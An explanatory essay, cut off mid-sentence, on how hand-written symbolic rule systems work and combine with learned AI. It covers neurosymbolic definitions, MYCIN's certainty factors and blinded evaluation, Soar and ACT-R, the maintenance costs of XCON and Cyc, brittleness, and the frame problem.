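# Hand-engineered symbolic systems as components of learned AI

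## What hand-engineered symbolic systems are and where they can sit in a learned one

A symbolic system is a computer program that applies explicit rules to human-readable statements. Examples include tax software and the part of a chess program that lists the legal moves. A symbolic system is hand-engineered when people write the statements and rules themselves. The large language models behind chatbots are instead learned. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit data. Engineers often put a hand-engineered part inside a learned system, or a learned part inside a hand-engineered one. Researchers call many of these combinations neurosymbolic because they join neural networks to symbolic systems.

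### One task done both ways

Suppose an office has to put each incoming letter in a tray, either Accounts or Complaints. A hand-engineered sorter starts from symbols, which are tokens that stand for something: "invoice" for a kind of document, "supplier" for a kind of sender. Symbols combine into statements such as "letter 12 comes from a supplier". A rule then tells the program what to do, or what to conclude, when certain statements hold. The office might write three:

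- If the sender is on the supplier list and the letter contains the word "invoice", put it in Accounts.
- If the letter contains the word "complaint", put it in Complaints.
- If neither rule applies, give the letter to a clerk.

A customer writes, "I am disappointed with your last invoice." The letter goes to the clerk because the customer is not a supplier and the letter does not contain the word "complaint". Anyone can see why it went there and can add a rule for disappointed customers.

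For the learned version, the office collects several thousand old letters and the trays that clerks chose for them. The program gives every word a weight for each tray, adds up the weights in a letter and picks the tray with the higher total. Whenever it picks wrongly during training, it shifts the weights a little towards the right answer. Suppose that after training, "invoice" adds 2.1 to Accounts and takes 0.4 from Complaints, while "disappointed" takes 0.5 from Accounts and adds 1.8 to Complaints. If the other words cancel out, the customer's letter scores 1.6 for Accounts and 1.4 for Complaints, so the program puts it in the wrong tray. Nobody chose those weights, and correcting them takes more examples and more training. But the learned sorter can handle thousands of phrasings that no rule-writer thought of. A neural network stacks many layers of such weighted sums, and a learned component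 is any part of a system whose behaviour comes from weights set by training.

Both sorters run on code that programmers wrote, but that does not make the learned one symbolic. As d'Avila Garcez (2025) points out in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a network written in Python is still a network. A sorter counts as symbolic or learned according to whether its sorting decisions come from readable rules or fitted weights.

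The office can also use a network and rules together. The network reads photographs of handwritten letters and outputs "invoice: yes, sender: Jones Ltd", and the rules determine the tray. Each part is a module with a defined input and output that the office can inspect or replace separately. The interface is the point where the network's numbers are turned into the symbol "invoice". If the network misreads "advice" as "invoice", the system will apply the rules correctly to a false statement.

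### Four origins of behaviour, and two meanings of "supervised"

People wrote the rule-based sorter's behaviour, and training fitted the learned sorter's behaviour to data. A program can also evolve a sorter by generating many candidates, scoring each on old letters, keeping the best, altering them and repeating. Behaviour can also come from a brain emulation, a simulation meant to reproduce a particular brain's parts and how they affect one another. An emulated clerk would sort letters as the original clerk did, though emulating a human clerk is still hypothetical.

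Many systems are partly hand-engineered and partly learned. Programmers gave AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, the rules of the game, and it learned in training which legal moves to prefer. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats learning as a scale, with pre-defined knowledge and no learning at one end. The paper also gives an example of symbolic rules that nobody wrote. A program called AnyBURL finds them by searching a knowledge graph, which is a database of things and the relations between them. The rules are explicit and readable, and can describe, for example, patterns that connect drugs, genes and symptoms.

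"Supervised" has two meanings that are easily confused. In machine learning, supervised training uses examples for which people have supplied the right answers, as the clerks did with the old letters. "Supervised" can also mean that people watch a system while it runs. Engineers speak of a human in the loop when the system waits for a person's decision, and of a human on the loop when it acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. A system can be supervised in either sense without the other. For example, an office can train a sorter on clerks' answers and then let it run all night with nobody watching, or write every rule by hand and have a clerk approve each letter.

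Human oversight does not automatically improve results. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026), which proposes a design for both kinds of oversight, cites an analysis of 370 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

### A short history

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, makes the classic argument that explicit symbols are enough for intelligence. Newell and Simon define a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions built out of them. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object, or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression that designates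 a process if it can carry out that process. For example, a supplier list designates suppliers, and a program interprets a sorting rule by executing it. They hypothesized that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The claim of sufficiency implies that people could in principle build intelligence out of symbols and rules, and the bolder claim of necessity implies that human brains are symbol systems too.

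In the following decade companies built expert systems, which hold a specialist's knowledge as a large set of if–then rules. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes how messy subjects such as human language need vast rule bases, which are hard to build and slow to search. In the early 2010s neural networks pulled far ahead of symbolic systems. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in a 2019 essay, "The bitter lesson", that researchers keep building human insight into their programs and keep losing to methods that put more computing power into search and learning.

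Sutton's argument applies more strongly to hand-written knowledge than to symbolic machinery, because search is itself often symbolic. The chess program Stockfish, for example, pairs a neural network with a tree of allowable moves. Sutton puts little weight on this distinction, and told Nature in 2025 that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". But in a poll that year, most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence did not expect neural networks alone to reach human-level intelligence. Practice has meanwhile moved towards combining neural and symbolic parts. Schmid's *Hybridization Beyond Modularity* leaves modular systems out of its classification of hybrid AI, on the ground that building from separate modules is now a universal design principle for complex AI systems.

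### Where a symbolic module can sit

A hand-engineered module can take any of these places in a system whose other parts people trained, evolved or copied from a brain:

- Training constraint: a rule adds a penalty during training whenever the network's output breaks it.
- Solver: a learned component translates a problem into a formal language, and a logic engine or planner works out the answer.
- Deduction partner or checker: a program derives what follows from a network's suggestions, or accepts or rejects a finished proof.
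- Evaluator and primitives: in an evolutionary search, people write the program that scores candidates and the ready-made operations from which candidates are built.
- Shield: a component blocks or replaces a learned controller's action when the action would break a stated rule.
- Harness: an ordinary program around a language model runs its loop, tools, memory and permissions.
- Connector: a program turns an emulated brain's output signals into movements of a body, and the body's sensations into input signals.

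Research covers these places unevenly. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, sorts work from 2020 to mid-2026 into nine patterns of connection. The patterns cover constraints, solvers, checkers and shields, but there is no separate pattern for evolutionary search or brain emulation. Constraints during training account for the largest share of the measured performance gains.

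### Kautz's six types

Many authors start from a scheme that the computer scientist Henry Kautz presented in a 2020 lecture. He sorted systems by whether the neural or the symbolic part contains or feeds the other. In his notation, Symbolic[Neuro] is a symbolic program that calls a neural network as a subroutine, and Neuro[Symbolic] is a neural network with symbolic reasoning inside it.

| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
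|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | Machine translation |
| 2 | A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo, whose tree search uses networks to judge moves and positions |
| 3 | A network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them | Answering questions about the objects in a picture |
| 4 | Symbolic rules or programs shape what a network trains on | A network that learns from mathematics problems solved by an algebra program |
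| 5 | Logical rules enter the network's weights or its measure of error | Logic Tensor Networks, which give statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1 |
| 6 | A network carries out symbolic reasoning within itself | No existing system, according to Kautz |

Type 3 systems can need less training data than pure networks. The roboticist Jiayuan Mao told Scientific American that a pure network needs 700,000 training examples to answer relational questions about pictures (is the rubber object behind the green one?) with 99% accuracy. She needs a tenth as many when the network only recognises the objects and a symbolic program does the reasoning. With 1% of the examples, this hybrid still reaches 92%.

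Types 1 and 6, at the ends of the scheme, are less settled. Scaraggi and colleagues repeat Kautz's view that nobody had built a type 6 system, while Mättas and colleagues classify networks that compute with differentiable logic as type 6. D'Avila Garcez denies that having symbols as input and output makes a language model neurosymbolic, which would remove type 1 from the scheme.

### Does calling a tool count?

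Language models now routinely call outside programs such as a calculator, a web search or a logic engine. Kautz's six types don't include this arrangement, and researchers disagree about whether it is neurosymbolic.

Mättas and colleagues choose which systems to include in their survey by how the parts connect. A system must have an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations, and those operations must constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or inference. Loose tool use doesn't qualify, and they class it as "adjacent context". The survey excludes the office's language model if it reads a supplier's web page before choosing a tray, but includes it if it writes a formal query that a database engine runs against the supplier list.

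De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, start from a stricter reading, in which the field unites neural learning with logic in a principled way, and they give it a formula. A logical formula φ is true or false depending on an interpretation ω, which assigns a value to every symbol. A network supplies a belief b, a weight for each interpretation. Inference multiplies the logical value l by the belief and adds up the results:

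F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω), summed over all ω

For example, a letter might belong in Accounts if it is an invoice or a payment reminder. A network gives a probability of 0.7 for "invoice" and 0.2 for "reminder", and the two are independent. The rule's condition is true in three of the four possible cases: both (0.14), invoice only (0.56) and reminder only (0.06). Adding these gives a probability of 0.76 that the letter belongs in Accounts. The logic selects which cases to add, using probabilities from the network. With infinitely many interpretations, the sum becomes an integral. De Smet and De Raedt fit more than two dozen existing systems to this pattern, none of which is a language model that calls tools.

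Chiatti and colleagues use a broad definition, in which the symbolic part can be any computer program, including one that a language model uses as a tool. D'Avila Garcez, one of their co-authors, allows in his own article that an AI agent becomes neurosymbolic once symbolic manipulation is added. Kautz seems to have moved to a similar view, since his research page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes the subject as giving language models formal reasoning tools. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, also count code interpreters, but leave open whether a Python interpreter qualifies in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes it true. A Python interpreter runs whatever code it receives as written, sensible or not, whereas a correct SAT solver's answer follows logically from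 the formula.

The definitions disagree less than they appear to. When a language model translates a problem into logic and an external solver does the inference, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) classes the result as neurosymbolic, and so does the rule that Mättas and colleagues apply. The remaining dispute is over systems where the model decides as it goes whether to use the tool. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness in neural reasoning, accepts tool use as a valid form of symbolic integration but calls current versions unprincipled, because the model may skip the tool, mistranslate the problem or override the result. The paper proposes letting formal conditions trigger the call and treating the solver's output as final. I find this distinction more useful than the label "neurosymbolic", which under the broad definition still covers a language model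 that receives the right total from a calculator and then writes down a different one.

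## How a rule-based system reasons and why people can control it

Each of the office's three sorting rules assigned a letter directly to a tray. In larger systems, one rule's conclusion can satisfy another rule's condition, so the program must store its conclusions and choose which rule to apply next. Most such programs are production systems, named after production rules, the technical term for if–then rules. A knowledge base holds the rules, and a working memory holds the facts of the current case, including those the program has worked out. The inference engine is a general program that applies the rules to the facts, and it can stay the same when the subject changes from letters to infections.

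### One letter, four cycles

Suppose the office adds an Urgent tray and writes five new rules:

1. If a letter's sender is on the supplier list, record that the letter is from a supplier.
2. If a letter is from a supplier and contains the word "invoice", record that it is a bill.
3. If a letter is a bill and has no tray yet, put it in Accounts.
4. If a letter is a bill, contains the words "final notice" and has no tray yet, put it in Urgent.
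5. If a letter has a tray, stop.

The engine repeats a cycle. It first matches the rules against working memory and lists every rule whose conditions hold. If there are several, it picks one, a step known as conflict resolution. Then it acts on that rule, which usually changes working memory. This engine prefers the rule with the most conditions and never fires a rule twice on the same facts. Here is what happens to a letter from Jones Ltd, a listed supplier, that contains both "invoice" and "final notice":

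| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule that fires | Working memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | sender on list; "invoice"; "final notice" |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | sender on list; "invoice"; "final notice"; from a supplier |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | sender on list; "invoice"; "final notice"; from a supplier; bill |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 | sender on list; "invoice"; "final notice"; from a supplier; bill; tray is Urgent |
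| 4 | 5 | 5 | no change, and the program stops |

In cycle 3, the outcome depended on the engine's policy of choosing the matching rule with more conditions. An engine that always fired the first matching rule on the list would have fired rule 3 and put the final notice in Accounts. So predicting what the program will do requires knowing the engine's policy as well as the rules.

### Working forwards and backwards

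The engine in this example uses forward chaining, which starts from the facts and adds whatever follows from them. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether the letter is a bill. Only rule 2 can establish that, and it requires a letter from a supplier that contains "invoice". Whether the letter is from a supplier becomes a new question, which the program settles by applying rule 1 to the supplier list. The program never looks for the words "final notice", because they don't affect whether the letter is a bill.

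A backward-chaining program can also ask a person for a fact that no rule supplies. Luger (2025), in *Current AI*, gives the example of a four-rule program that diagnoses car faults. To find out whether the spark plugs are at fault, the program works back to whether fuel is reaching the engine, and asks whether there is fuel in the tank and in the carburettor. It asks about the lights only if the spark plug theory fails. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, also used backward chaining. Its developers report in *Major Lessons from This Work* that forward chaining would have given equally good advice by equivalent reasoning, but that they chose backward chaining because it was simple and kept the questions focused.

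Forward chaining can be slow if the engine tests every condition against every fact in every cycle. With 500 rules of three conditions each and 1,000 facts, that makes 1.5 million tests per cycle, although a typical cycle changes only one or two facts. In the 1970s Charles Forgy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, devised the Rete algorithm to avoid most of this work. Rete arranges the conditions in a network and stores which facts have satisfied which conditions, including incomplete matches. When a fact changes, the engine sends only that fact through the network. In the example, this takes at most 1,500 tests for each changed fact, plus the work of joining it to stored matches. Rules that share a condition can also share its test, so the engine checks "is a bill" once for rules 3 and 4. Rete uses more memory but finds the same matching rules.

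### MYCIN's rules

Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University began MYCIN in 1972 to advise on antibiotics for serious infections. A laboratory usually needs a day or two to identify an organism, but a very ill patient often cannot wait, so the doctor has to choose drugs on partial evidence. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a 1972 study of a 500-bed hospital in which a panel of experts judged 13% of antibiotic decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

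MYCIN's developers first tried storing the medical knowledge as a network of linked concepts. They switched to rules partly because the doctors on the team could follow and criticise a chain of rules. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-positive (a laboratory staining result), is round and grows in chains, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is streptococcus. MYCIN keeps a list of the rules that can settle each kind of question, so to identify an organism, it can go straight to the relevant rules. The medical rules are separate from the engine that applies them, and the team later used the engine, under the name EMYCIN, to build advice programs for other branches of medicine and for engineering.

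The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). These numbers replaced phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", which the doctors had used to describe their evidence. Facts have certainty factors too, and a rule's conditions together are only as certain as the least certain one. Suppose MYCIN has a certainty of 1.0 for an organism's stain, 0.8 for its shape and 0.6 for whether it needs oxygen. The conditions together have a certainty of 0.6, so a rule with a certainty factor of 0.8 supports its conclusion with a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If any condition has a certainty of 0.2 or below, it counts as unmet and the rule does not fire.

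When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, MYCIN combines them as X + Y(1 − X). Strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half the gap between 0.6 and certainty.

Opposing evidence caused more trouble. MYCIN originally totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the total against from the total for. Eight or nine supporting rules might produce 0.999, and a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would then bring the result down to 0.199, just under the threshold. The developers acknowledge in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that this sometimes led to wrong conclusions. From about 1977 they divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals. With this change, the same evidence gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, which is more than 0.99.

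Certainty factors look like probabilities, but many also reflect how harmful it would be to miss a diagnosis. For example, MYCIN's rule for burn patients gives extra weight to Pseudomonas, a bacterium that is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics.

Two members of the project, William Clancey and Greg Cooper, tested how much the exact numbers mattered. They rounded the certainty factors of all the rules to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. Rounding to the nearest 0.2 changed the list of suspected organisms in three cases and the treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three. One drug often works against many organisms, so rounding would probably have mattered more in a program that had to identify a single organism.

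### The blinded evaluation

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods picked the cases from a county hospital's records. Five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a postdoctoral fellow, a hospital resident and a medical student prescribed treatment based on the same written summaries that MYCIN received. With MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

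Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the rater thought it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority of raters (five or more of the eight), out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
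|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

In these results, MYCIN did about as well as the specialists. They are weak evidence that it was better, since it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The differences among the prescribers were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but that test covered all ten together, including the student, and did not test MYCIN separately. The treatment actually given did as well as MYCIN on the case-by-case count, but the hospital's doctors used more drugs. They prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one or none would have been enough.

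The raters also disagreed with one another. In one case, four prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice.

MYCIN worked from prepared summaries, so the study could not show whether busy doctors would enter the right facts or take its advice. The developers had planned to test this on hospital wards but never did, and they retired the infectious disease rules in 1978.

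### Soar and ACT-R

Psychologists and computer scientists have also used production systems as models of the mind. A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for how a mind stores memories, makes decisions and learns. Researchers add the knowledge needed for a particular task. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (Serov, 2026) reports more than 300 such designs and lists Soar and ACT-R among the best-known hybrids of symbolic and non-symbolic processing. In both, people write the structure and the initial rules, and the program learns some of the numerical values from experience.

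John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in the early 1980s. All of its matching rules fire at once, but a rule cannot select Soar's next step by itself. Rules propose possible steps, called operators, and express preferences among them, and a fixed procedure then selects one. If the preferences don't determine which operator to select, Soar treats the choice as a new problem. It can store the solution as a new rule, so a running Soar program may contain rules that nobody wrote. It can also learn numerical preferences from rewards.

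ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, simulates how people carry out mental tasks, including how long they take. It fires one rule at a time. When several rules match, it picks the one with the highest utility, a learned number to which it adds some random noise. After a reward R, it updates the utility U of a rule that led there:

U ← U + α(R − U)

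The learning rate α sets how far a rule's utility U moves towards the reward R. If U = 2, α = 0.2 and R = 7, the new utility is 2 + 0.2 × (7 − 2) = 3. A second reward of 7 raises it to 3.8, and further ones bring it closer to 7. ACT-R reduces R for each rule by the time between the rule's firing and the reward, so the rules that fired earliest get the least credit.

Learning of this kind only partly weakens control. The written conditions still determine when an ACT-R rule may fire and what it does. But two copies of a system with identical rules can make different choices if their histories differ, so predicting a choice requires knowing the current utilities as well as the rules.

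Researchers have since connected both architectures to language models. James Kirk and colleagues built a Soar agent that prompts a language model for suggestions when it learns a household task, such as tidying a kitchen. The agent checks each suggestion against its knowledge of the room and its abilities, and prompts the model to repair those that don't fit. Siyu Wu and colleagues converted ACT-R's decision process into numbers and fed them into a language model. The Soar agent's rules can still reject a bad suggestion, whereas in the ACT-R design the language model produces the final answer. Theodore Sumers and colleagues borrowed only Soar's overall design, proposing that language-model agents should have separate memories and a repeated decision cycle.

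### Tracing a conclusion

In a rule system, a user can find out exactly how the program reached a conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN records each consultation as a tree of goals. For each goal, the record shows what the program asked, which rules it tried and, where a rule failed, which condition made it fail.

Suppose MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, MYCIN displays its current goal, which is to determine the organism's category, and the rule it is using, with three conditions already established and the one it is asking about. If the doctor types HOW and the number of an established condition, MYCIN shows which rule established it or that the doctor supplied the fact. The rules are combinations of about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the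 program can translate any rule into English without anyone having to write each explanation by hand.

A trace of this kind comes from the computation itself, so people can follow it from a wrong answer back to the rule or fact that caused it. It does not show why anyone should believe the rule. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, ran into this problem when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN has no record of that reason. A doctor considering breaking the rule in an emergency would want to know that the danger was discoloured teeth.

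Clancey also found unstated purposes in the order of a rule's conditions. A rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was over 17 so that MYCIN wouldn't ask about a child's drinking, but the rule didn't state this reason. The order of the rules themselves had no medical meaning, because MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them. It therefore could give no medical reason for asking about alcoholism before steroids.

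Readable rules can also be wrong. Rule 2 in the office treats any supplier's letter that contains "invoice" as a bill, including one that reads "Thank you for paying our invoice." The rule is clear, but its author may not notice the fault until such a letter arrives. In medicine, the engineer may also misunderstand the expert. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, observe that such misunderstandings often go unnoticed until the program makes a mistake. Clancey later suggested that a more accurate title for MYCIN's rule listing would have described it as the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

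### Listing the possible answers

The people who write a rule system can decide in advance everything it is able to conclude or do. MYCIN can name only the 120 organisms on its list, whatever the doctor types. A language model that writes free text is not limited to conclusions chosen in advance.

MYCIN's developers could review the list, but not every diagnosis that the program might assemble from it. MYCIN may recommend treatment for several suspected organisms at once, and the developers estimated that there were about a billion possible sets of six. An answer on the list can also be wrong for a given patient.

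A closed list can also exclude the correct answer. MYCIN at first covered only bacteria, so it could not have identified a fungus as the cause of an infection, whatever the symptoms. Its developers added viruses and fungi when they extended it to meningitis, which all three can cause.

### Changing one rule

Luger writes that the rules of an expert system are independent of each other, so a developer can simply replace a faulty one with a better one. MYCIN's developers had the same aim, and this worked well while the program was small. Shortliffe could show the doctors at each meeting what the program did with the rules they had given him.

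The meningitis rules made it harder to defend the principle that each rule stands on its own. Victor Yu, the doctor writing them in 1976, gave many of them strengths of 0.2 or less, because in practice doctors add up many small signs. Several colleagues objected by email. Clancey argued that such rules had an effect only in combination, and that anyone who adjusted one to improve the program's results would be abandoning that principle. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without harming the rest. Yu replied that he considered the signs independent. According to a colleague's summary, he set the numbers by a consistent scale and did not change them when he disliked a result.

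A simple calculation supports the objectors. Suppose five rules, each of strength 0.05, support the same conclusion. Together they reach 0.23, which is over the threshold of 0.2, but any four of them reach only 0.19. Deleting one of the five therefore cancels the conclusion and every later rule that depends on it. The person who deleted the rule could not have predicted this from its text.

Rewriting a rule can change the result even when the logic stays the same. For example, the rule "if A, B or C, then D", with a strength of 0.5, gives D a certainty of 0.5 when A, B and C are all certain. Splitting it into three rules of the same strength, one for each condition, raises D's certainty to 0.875, because MYCIN treats each rule as new evidence.

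A developer who changes a rule has to rerun old cases. EMYCIN has a tool for this, which compares the new results with stored correct ones and explains the differences. Retesting catches many mistakes, but Suwa and colleagues warn that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a set of rules is free of errors.

### Checking every case

If the rules are exact and there are few possible values, a program can check every case instead of a sample. Suwa and colleagues wrote such a checker for ONCOCIN, a rule system that advised doctors on treating cancer patients in drug trials. For each decision, the checker tabulates every combination of the conditions that the rules use. It then looks for combinations that no rule covers and combinations where two rules give different answers or repeat each other.

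In one example, a drug's dose depended on whether the patient's blood counts were good enough, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle after heavy radiation. The checker went through the eight possible combinations and found one pair of conflicting rules, one pair of duplicates and two combinations with no rule. Duplicates do little harm in ONCOCIN, which stops at the first rule that succeeds, but they would make MYCIN count the same evidence twice. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a program called CHECK that also detects circular chains, in which a rule depends on its own conclusion.

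Such tables grow quickly, since 20 yes-or-no conditions make over a million combinations. A SAT solver can often answer the same questions without checking the combinations one at a time. Neither method can supply medical knowledge. When ONCOCIN's checker proposed a missing rule, it left the dose blank for an expert to fill in. It also proposed rules for some combinations that could never occur in a patient.

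People can also prove properties of a rule system. In the office, for example, they can prove that no letter ends up in two trays, because only rules 3 and 4 assign a tray, both require that the letter has none yet, and the engine fires one rule at a time. The proof covers every possible letter, including kinds that nobody in the office has thought of. It would fail if the engine fired all matching rules at once, because rules 3 and 4 would then both assign a tray to the final notice from Jones Ltd. The proof also doesn't show that the facts in working memory are true. If a swindler sends a false invoice in the name of Jones Ltd, the program will still put it in exactly one tray.

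## Where hand-written knowledge runs out

A rule base can be free of contradictions and still be out of date. The office's supplier list becomes wrong when a new supplier sends its first invoice, and somebody has to notice and correct it. That takes minutes with five rules, but in the 1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had thousands to maintain.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

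DEC's customers chose the parts of their computers from a long catalogue, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. DEC's technical editors checked every order by hand and could not keep up. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University therefore built R1, a production system that DEC renamed XCON. It worked forwards from the order, adding missing parts and placing each one in a cabinet. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

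The experts could not supply all their knowledge at the start. They often forgot an exception when asked for one, but recognised it when they saw an impossible cabinet layout. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune* describes a test in late 1979 in which six experts spent one to two hours on each of 50 orders. The developers corrected the rules and ran the orders again before the factory started using the program.

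XCON had about 250 rules in an April 1979 demonstration and about 3,300 by November 1983. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) puts the total at 6,200, with about half changing every year, or about 12 every working day. The program still performed well, but it was getting harder to change.

The work also needed staff with unusual skills. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, recalls that most of DEC's first maintenance group were engineers with no expertise in AI, and none of them knew the language McDermott's team had written the rules in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. DEC later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

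DEC's products were too complex for one person to keep track of, so it divided the rules into modules and let maintainers specialise. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a different approach at AT&T. A program called PROSE held descriptions of telephone equipment in a deliberately limited logic, which let it detect many contradictions automatically. Yet some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's. The better language made each change easier, but product designers and marketing departments still determined how many changes there were.

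### Cyc and the size of common sense

XCON only had to cover one company's catalogue, but Doug Lenat's Cyc had to cover common sense. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). Encyclopedias leave such facts out, so Lenat's staff had to find them.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff wrote its rules. They looked for places where a writer relied on the reader's common sense, such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. Staff then looked for the most general version of that knowledge that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads", and wrote it in logic. Generalising meant far fewer rules. Cyc uses a single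 rule about the biological classification of species to conclude that a moose is not a mouse, whereas it would have needed about a hundred million rules to cover every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing separately.

Even so, the work took four decades and 2,000 person-years, and produced tens of millions of assertions. When Lenat's company, Cycorp, tried larger teams, total output usually fell because the teams lost coherence.

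Cyc could produce arguments a hundred steps long in seconds, with a source for every step. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lenat had declared it ready for practical work after 31 years. One early project helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. But Lenat had originally planned for Cyc to learn by reading once people had typed in enough knowledge, and in 1991 he expected this to begin at about 10 million facts. Cyc eventually reached 30 million, at a cost of $200 million, but still did not start learning by reading, according to an essay by Yuxi Liu that *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes. The assertions themselves were affordable, at less than $7 each.

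Few researchers outside Cycorp adopted Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be because the system was closed. Cyc's secrecy also makes it hard to tell how much of its failure was due to the idea and how much to the way Cycorp pursued it.

### Cases the authors left out

Lenat wanted to fix the brittleness of expert systems. A brittle program works well on the cases its developers had in mind but fails abruptly just outside them, because each rule mentions only the features its writer thought of and the program ignores everything else. In one of Lenat's examples, a program for diagnosing diseases is given a description of the reddish spots on a rusty car and diagnoses the car with measles.

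A well-known real case comes from TALE-SPIN, a program that James Meehan wrote at Yale University in the 1970s to make up animal fables. Meehan represented falling as gravity moving a character downwards. The program also had a rule that anyone in a river drowns unless they can get out or a friend rescues them. When an ant fell into a river, the program inferred that gravity had gone in too. It then concluded that gravity drowned, because gravity had no legs or wings to get out with and no friends to rescue it.

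Both rules make sense for ants and birds. Meehan had not written that only living things can drown, because no human reader would need to be told. Adding the missing condition is easy after seeing the story, but it doesn't fix other omissions. DEC dealt with such gaps in XCON by having former technical editors review its output and report mistakes.

### What an action leaves unchanged

Programs that plan actions need another kind of knowledge that people never think to state. Suppose the office buys a robot to move letters between trays. Its author writes that after the robot moves letter 12 to Accounts, letter 12 is in Accounts. In ordinary logic, it does not follow that letter 12 is still from Jones Ltd, or that letter 13 is still in Complaints. The author has to add statements that moving a letter does not change its sender or move other letters.

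The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969, is that a programmer who describes actions in logic has to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. With 50 actions and 400 facts, there are 20,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes three facts, 150 pairs describe a change, and the programmer needs 19,850 more statements to say that the other facts stay the same.

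The obvious remedy is a general rule that facts stay the same unless something changes them. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that this rule is harder to state in logic than it looks. In their example, somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a man. The logic selects the story with the fewest exceptions to this rule. In the intended story, the gun stays loaded and the man dies, which is one exception. In another story, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. This is also one exception, so the logic does not determine which story is correct.

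Raymond Reiter published a neat solution for many cases in 1991. For each fact, the author writes one statement of this form:

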